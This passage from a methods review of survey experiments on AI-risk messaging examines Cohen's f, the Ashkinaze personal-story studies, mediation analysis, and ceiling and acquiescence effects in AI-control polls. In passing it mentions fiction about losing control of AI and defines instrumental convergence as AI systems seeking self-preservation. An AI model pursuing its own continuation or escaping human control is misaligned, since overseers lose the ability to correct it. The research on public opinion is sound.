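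The two-step method isn't reliable enough to replace an experiment, either. Before a New York jury convicted Donald Trump in May 2024, YouGov asked his supporters how they would vote after each possible verdict. Their answers implied that a conviction would reduce his support among them by about 10 percentage points. After the verdict, more than 60% said it had made them more likely to vote for him. Interviews with the same people before and after the verdict showed almost no change in how they intended to vote.

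Wilson also describes the texts as having a "moderate impact" on concern, because a statistic called Cohen's f came to 0.228. But this statistic measures how much the four texts differed from one another. It would be zero if all four had doubled everyone's concern. It is also rarely close to zero in a small study, because the averages of small groups differ by chance. For four groups and 100 people:

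f = √(F × 3/96)

F is the ratio of the variation between the groups to the variation within them, and it averages about 1 when all the texts are equally effective. An F of 1 gives an f of 0.177. Wilson's f for support for regulation was 0.176, so the differences between his texts were about as large as chance alone would produce. For concern, f was somewhat higher, but the differences were not significant (P = 0.179).

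A fictional story about gradually losing control of AI scored highest on both questions, which fits Ward's results on vividness. The text reporting experts' warnings scored lower, as Engagious might have predicted. But the pilot had just 25 readers per text, so its results are only a hint about which text to test next.

Asking people the same question before and after an event measures change better than asking them how much they changed. The organisers of the Harvard book event did this and found that the audience's estimates of existential risk rose. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that people who already knew the subject well changed their estimates less, and that those whose estimates rose more also tended to become more confident. The researchers take the second pattern as a sign of genuine belief change, but people who wanted to please the speaker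 might also have raised both answers. The survey had no comparable audience at an unrelated talk, so its results could fit either explanation.

### Scenarios and videos with random assignment

Few recent experiments have compared a vivid AI scenario with a neutral text. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, randomly gave 111 AI experts one of four passages. One was a vivid near-future scenario from Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay series *Situational Awareness*. Two were warnings by the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Bill Joy. The fourth, the baseline, was a *WIRED* article about preventing the misuse of AI that mentioned neither existential risk nor artificial general intelligence. Before and after reading, participants rated nine statements, including one that catastrophic risks from advanced AI are overstated.

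Field found only a slight movement towards concern, too weak to show that the passages had any effect. With about 28 people per passage, a comparison of two groups would usually detect only a difference of 0.75 standard deviations or more. Asking the questions twice helps, because researchers can subtract differences that existed beforehand. If people's first and second answers correlated at 0.8, that threshold would fall to about 0.45 standard deviations, which is still well above the effect one passage is likely to have.

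Experts may also be hard to persuade for reasons that don't apply to the public. Many of Field's participants had probably heard the case for existential risk before, although 63% knew little or nothing about instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would seek some of the same things, such as self-preservation. Only about one in ten of the people he invited took part.

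Evidence from another field is discouraging about using film to make a catastrophe feel real. *The Promise of AI-Generated Video Designs for Survey Experiments in International Relations* (2026) describes a preregistered experiment that compared an AI-generated video with a long text, the same kind of text with AI-generated images, and a short text. The video did not do as well as the researchers had expected. Viewers have already seen plenty of real news footage of international relations, so a film about losing control of AI could do better. A campaign group can find out cheaply by testing its script as plain text first and paying for the film only if a randomised comparison shows that the pictures add something.

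## Whether feeling closer to a risk changes policy support

Campaigners who make a danger feel close usually hope to build support for a policy against it. The best evidence on whether this works comes from two experiments that Ashkinaze and colleagues ran in 2026, though neither concerned AI risk. One covered science funding, with 1,007 Americans, and the other satellite cybersecurity, with 894. Feelings of closeness rose by almost the same amount in both, but support rose a lot for satellite cybersecurity and little, if at all, for science funding.

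### Writing a story about your own life

Participants in these experiments used AI as a writing tool. They first answered questions about their lives, such as their greatest health concern and how they spend a typical Friday afternoon. The As-If Machine, a program built on large language models, used each participant's answers to write the opening of a story with that participant as the main character. Participants then continued their stories for six or seven minutes. Whenever they paused, the program suggested the next few words, which they could accept or ignore.

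In the science-funding story, she calls to book a specialist and learns that the earliest appointment is 14 months away because the hospital has lost a federal training grant. In the satellite story, a cyberattack disables a satellite network, and navigation, card payments and phone service fail for days. The program added details such as how much cash she keeps at home and whom she would most want to reach.

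One of the two control groups read an expert-written story on the same issue, about either a girl whose cancer was cured by immunotherapy or a satellite attack in a scenario from a NATO workshop. This comparison tests whether the personal story has a larger effect than an ordinary one. The other group used the same program to write about meeting a celebrity or hearing sounds turn into colours, so they had the novelty and effort of co-writing but learned nothing about the issue.

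| Effect of the personal story, in SDs | Science funding | Satellite cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|
| Closeness, compared with the expert story | 0.36 | 0.38 |
| Closeness, compared with unrelated writing | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Policy attitudes, compared with the expert story | 0.16 | 0.54 |
| Policy attitudes, compared with unrelated writing | 0.10 (not significant) | 0.67 |

The effects on attitudes to satellite cybersecurity are very large for this kind of research. On a scale from 0 to 100, participants' average readiness to vote against a candidate who had cut satellite cybersecurity funding was 72 after the personal story, 62 after the expert story and 58 after unrelated writing. But participants answered minutes after finishing the story, and they only said what they would do.

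The personal story is also a bundled treatment. It is about the participants, but it also differs from the expert story in its plot and in the work participants put in.

### Why support rose for only one issue

Ashkinaze and colleagues suggest that closeness changes attitudes more when people haven't yet made up their minds. Over two years, 493 stories in a large archive of US national news mentioned science funding, while 17 mentioned satellite or space cybersecurity. In their written comments, 13.7% of participants in the science study referred to a view or knowledge they already had, compared with 6.5% in the satellite study.

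In the science study, among people who rated their familiarity with science funding at 1 or 2 out of 7, the personal story raised support by 0.32 standard deviations compared with the expert story. Among everyone else, the effect was zero.

But familiarity doesn't explain the gap between the two studies, because 48% of participants fell into the low-familiarity group in both. Even the people who knew more about satellite cybersecurity moved by 0.47 SDs, more than the people who knew least about science funding did. Perhaps people form opinions on science funding without feeling that they know much about it.

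Political polarisation is another possible explanation. In the control groups, participants' ideology explained more of the variation in attitudes to science funding (3.9%) than to satellite cybersecurity (0.7%), but both figures are small. If partisan loyalty had blocked the message, we might also expect the message's effect to vary with ideology, but it didn't reliably do so in either study.

The attitude questions also changed between the studies, which may matter as much as the change of topic. The science study had only two, one of which asked participants how much American science had benefited them personally over the past decade. A story about a future delay in treatment gives people little reason to revise that opinion, and the average answer was 3.84 out of 5 after the personal story and 3.83 after unrelated writing.

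The other question was what share of federal spending should go to the National Institutes of Health, which funds medical research. The average answer was 19% after the personal story and 17% after unrelated writing. The standard deviation was more than 20 points, though, so many people were presumably guessing.

The researchers couldn't tell whether the story had little effect or had changed something they hadn't measured, so they wrote seven new questions for the satellite study about the importance of the issue, spending and voting. One asked how important satellite cybersecurity was to the participant personally, which is close to asking whether it felt relevant to their life. This overlap can't explain the whole result, because answers to the spending questions alone shifted by 0.51 SDs compared with the expert story.

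Ashkinaze and colleagues found little evidence that changes to the program, differences between the samples or high initial scores explained the gap. The expert story about the girl with cancer was more moving than the one about satellites, which may account for about a fifth of the gap in that comparison. But the researchers changed the topic and the questions together, so repeating the science experiment with the seven new questions would show how much each contributed.

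Like Roniger's fearful article, the satellite story changed opinions even though some participants found it hard to believe. In the satellite study, 37% of substantive complaints were that the scenario was implausible, and one person called it "a bit too doomsday to be believable". Implausibility was a less common complaint in the science study, where attitudes moved less.

About 13% of complaints in the science study came from people who were so absorbed in their own predicament that they paid less attention to funding policy. This complaint is more worrying for campaigners who rely on personal stories, because a story about losing your job to AI could have the same effect if it leaves out what a government might do.

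### Did closeness cause the change in support?

Ashkinaze and colleagues used a mediation analysis to divide the story's effect on attitudes into two parts:

total effect = effect through closeness + effect by all other routes

In the satellite study, 0.54 of the 0.67 SDs gained over unrelated writing appeared to come through closeness. The same calculation for science funding gives a strange result:

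0.10 = 0.33 − 0.23

Taken literally, these estimates mean that the story raised support by 0.33 SDs by making the issue feel close and lowered it by 0.23 SDs in some other way. This could have happened if the story made people pay less attention to the policy, but it is at least as likely that the analysis overstates the effect of closeness.

As with fear in Roniger's study, how close people felt to the issue was not randomly assigned. Someone whose father is waiting for a cancer specialist will probably feel close to science funding and support it, whichever group she is in. Participants also answered the closeness and policy questions in the same survey, so someone who already favoured more funding may, for that reason, have said the issue felt relevant to her life.

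Ashkinaze and colleagues calculated that a hidden influence of this kind would cancel the estimated effect through closeness only if it produced a correlation of about 0.4 between the unexplained parts of the closeness and policy answers in the science study, and about 0.6 in the satellite study. A weak influence therefore wouldn't be enough, but the calculation can't rule out a strong one.

The two control groups provide a more direct check, because chance decided who read the expert story and who did the unrelated writing. The expert stories made the issue feel closer by 0.44 SDs for science funding and 0.52 for satellites. Among people who did the unrelated writing, each additional SD of closeness went with 0.42 SDs more support for science funding and 0.59 for satellite cybersecurity. If closeness caused all of that, we can predict what the expert stories should have done:

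| Expert story compared with unrelated writing, in SDs | Science funding | Satellite cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|
| Rise in closeness | 0.44 | 0.52 |
| Predicted rise in support | 0.19 | 0.30 |
| Actual difference in support | −0.06 | 0.12 |
| Approximate 95% interval | −0.21 to 0.09 | −0.04 to 0.28 |

Both intervals exclude the prediction, though only narrowly for satellites. People came to feel about half an SD closer to each issue, but their support rose by much less than the correlation implies, or not at all. The expert stories could have had other effects that offset any gain in support from feeling closer. For example, a story about a girl cured by science may have suggested that research was doing well without more money.

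Climate research shows a similar gap between correlational and experimental results. *Does psychological distance to climate change affect climate action?* (Langlais, Mauduy and colleagues, 2026) combined the results of earlier studies. In 40 correlational studies with 36,305 people, those who felt further from climate change took less climate action, with a correlation of −0.24. But in 34 experiments with 57,855 people, attempts to reduce that distance had an effect equivalent to a correlation of 0.03, or a difference of about 0.06 standard deviations between two groups of equal size.

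Their outcome was climate action rather than policy support, so the figure doesn't directly apply here. Langlais and colleagues also found larger effects when an experiment changed several kinds of distance at once. The personal stories changed several kinds too, by setting a present-day crisis in the participant's own life.

### Is support for AI safety already too high to rise?

Perhaps messages about AI fail to increase policy support because most people already agree with the policy. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports a June survey of 1,007 likely American voters, who responded to three statements about keeping AI under control:

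| Statement | Agree | Disagree | Not sure | Room left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The most powerful AI systems should have a guaranteed off switch | 86% | 6% | 9% | 14 points |
| Loss of control is a serious risk, and Congress should ensure it is addressed | 84% | 7% | 10% | 16 points |
| Companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show they can control it | 82% | 8% | 10% | 18 points |

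The last column is 100 minus the share who agree, which is the most that any message could add. A realistic message adds far less:

rise in support = share who don't yet agree × share of them who change their minds

A message could be equally persuasive on two policies but appear to fail on the one that already has more support. If it persuades one in ten of the people who don't yet agree, support for congressional action would rise by 1.6 points (16 × 0.1), while support for a policy that starts at 40% would rise by 6 points (60 × 0.1). Detecting the 6-point rise takes about 1,060 people per group, but detecting the 1.6-point rise takes about 7,900, far more than any experiment on AI messages has had.

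### How much the wording inflates agreement

The true room for improvement is probably larger than 14 to 18 points, because people tend to agree with survey statements (acquiescence bias). Cruz, Bouyamourn and Ornstein (2026), in *Survey Quality and Acquiescence Bias*, measured this tendency by randomly showing people either a claim about political news or its opposite. On the survey platform Cint, support for a claim was about 12 points higher when people were shown the claim than when they were shown its opposite. The gap was 5 points on a better panel, and 15 in an earlier study on Cint, then called Lucid.

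The AI Policy Institute recruited its voters through Cint. We can't subtract the full 12 or 15 points from its figures, because that gap includes bias in both directions. If the bias is equally strong each way, a single positive statement inflates agreement by about half the gap, or 6 to 7 points. A YouGov experiment on British aid to Ukraine suggests similar inflation. Between 22% and 24% agreed that the government was not doing enough, but only 17% chose "too little" when they could also choose "too much" or "about the right amount".

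A correction of 6 or 7 points would lower the 84% for congressional action to about 77% or 78%. This estimate is rough because people may have firmer views on AI than on obscure political rumours. The institute gave less weight to respondents who failed attention checks, but Cruz and colleagues found that such checks don't fully solve the problem. The institute also notes that YouGov got similar results when it repeated some of the institute's questions in 2023. This gives some reassurance about the panel, but YouGov used identical wording, so the comparison can't show whether the wording inflates agreement.

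The statements are also one-sided, since none mentions a cost or an opposing argument. In another YouGov experiment, about whether Britain should leave the European Convention on Human Rights, including a reason for only one side shifted answers by 13 to 18 points. Agreeing with the statement about Congress also means accepting two claims at once.

AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026) includes eight proposals presented with arguments from both supporters and critics. Support ranged from 55% for shared international safety standards to 71% for compulsory safety tests before release. These policies differ from the three control requirements, so wording may not be the only reason support was lower. Still, support could rise by 29 to 45 points before reaching 100%.

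Support for a temporary ban on more powerful AI systems depended on the alternative. When the only other option was no regulation, 63% chose the ban, but only 21% chose it when the alternative was compulsory safety measures. Support had room to grow in both cases, so if a message arguing for a pause in AI development has little effect, the reason can't be that nearly everyone already agreed.

Even when almost everyone supports a policy, a message can make their support stronger. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) reports that 89% wanted AI companies to publish their safety test results, but only 55% strongly supported this. On a scale from 1 (strongly oppose) to 4 (strongly support), the average was 3.41, with a standard deviation of 0.76. The average could still rise by about 0.78 SDs, so a study that measures strength of support has plenty of room to detect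 an effect.

### Which null results a ceiling could explain

High existing support could help explain why Engagious's account of the Hugging Face incident and Brodeur and colleagues' negative texts added little policy support.

A ceiling effect is a poor explanation for Menon and Zhang's null result on policies to soften job losses. Near-universal support for an off switch does not show how many people want a basic income. A ceiling could explain the result only if their own control group's answers on those policies were already near the top of the scale.

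The same goes for Zhang's earlier null results on workplace automation, since studies by Golin and Rauh and by Battiston and colleagues found that similar opinions could still change.

The satellite study also shows that support can start fairly high and still rise a good deal. Participants rated the personal importance of satellite cybersecurity at 69 out of 100 after unrelated writing and 83 after the personal story, which is almost half of the largest possible increase.

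Researchers could test the ceiling explanation by asking about policies both before and after the message. If a ceiling is hiding the message's effect, support should rise among people who were undecided or opposed at the start, compared with similar people in a control group. If support doesn't rise among the undecided and opposed people who saw the message either, the message has failed for some other reason.
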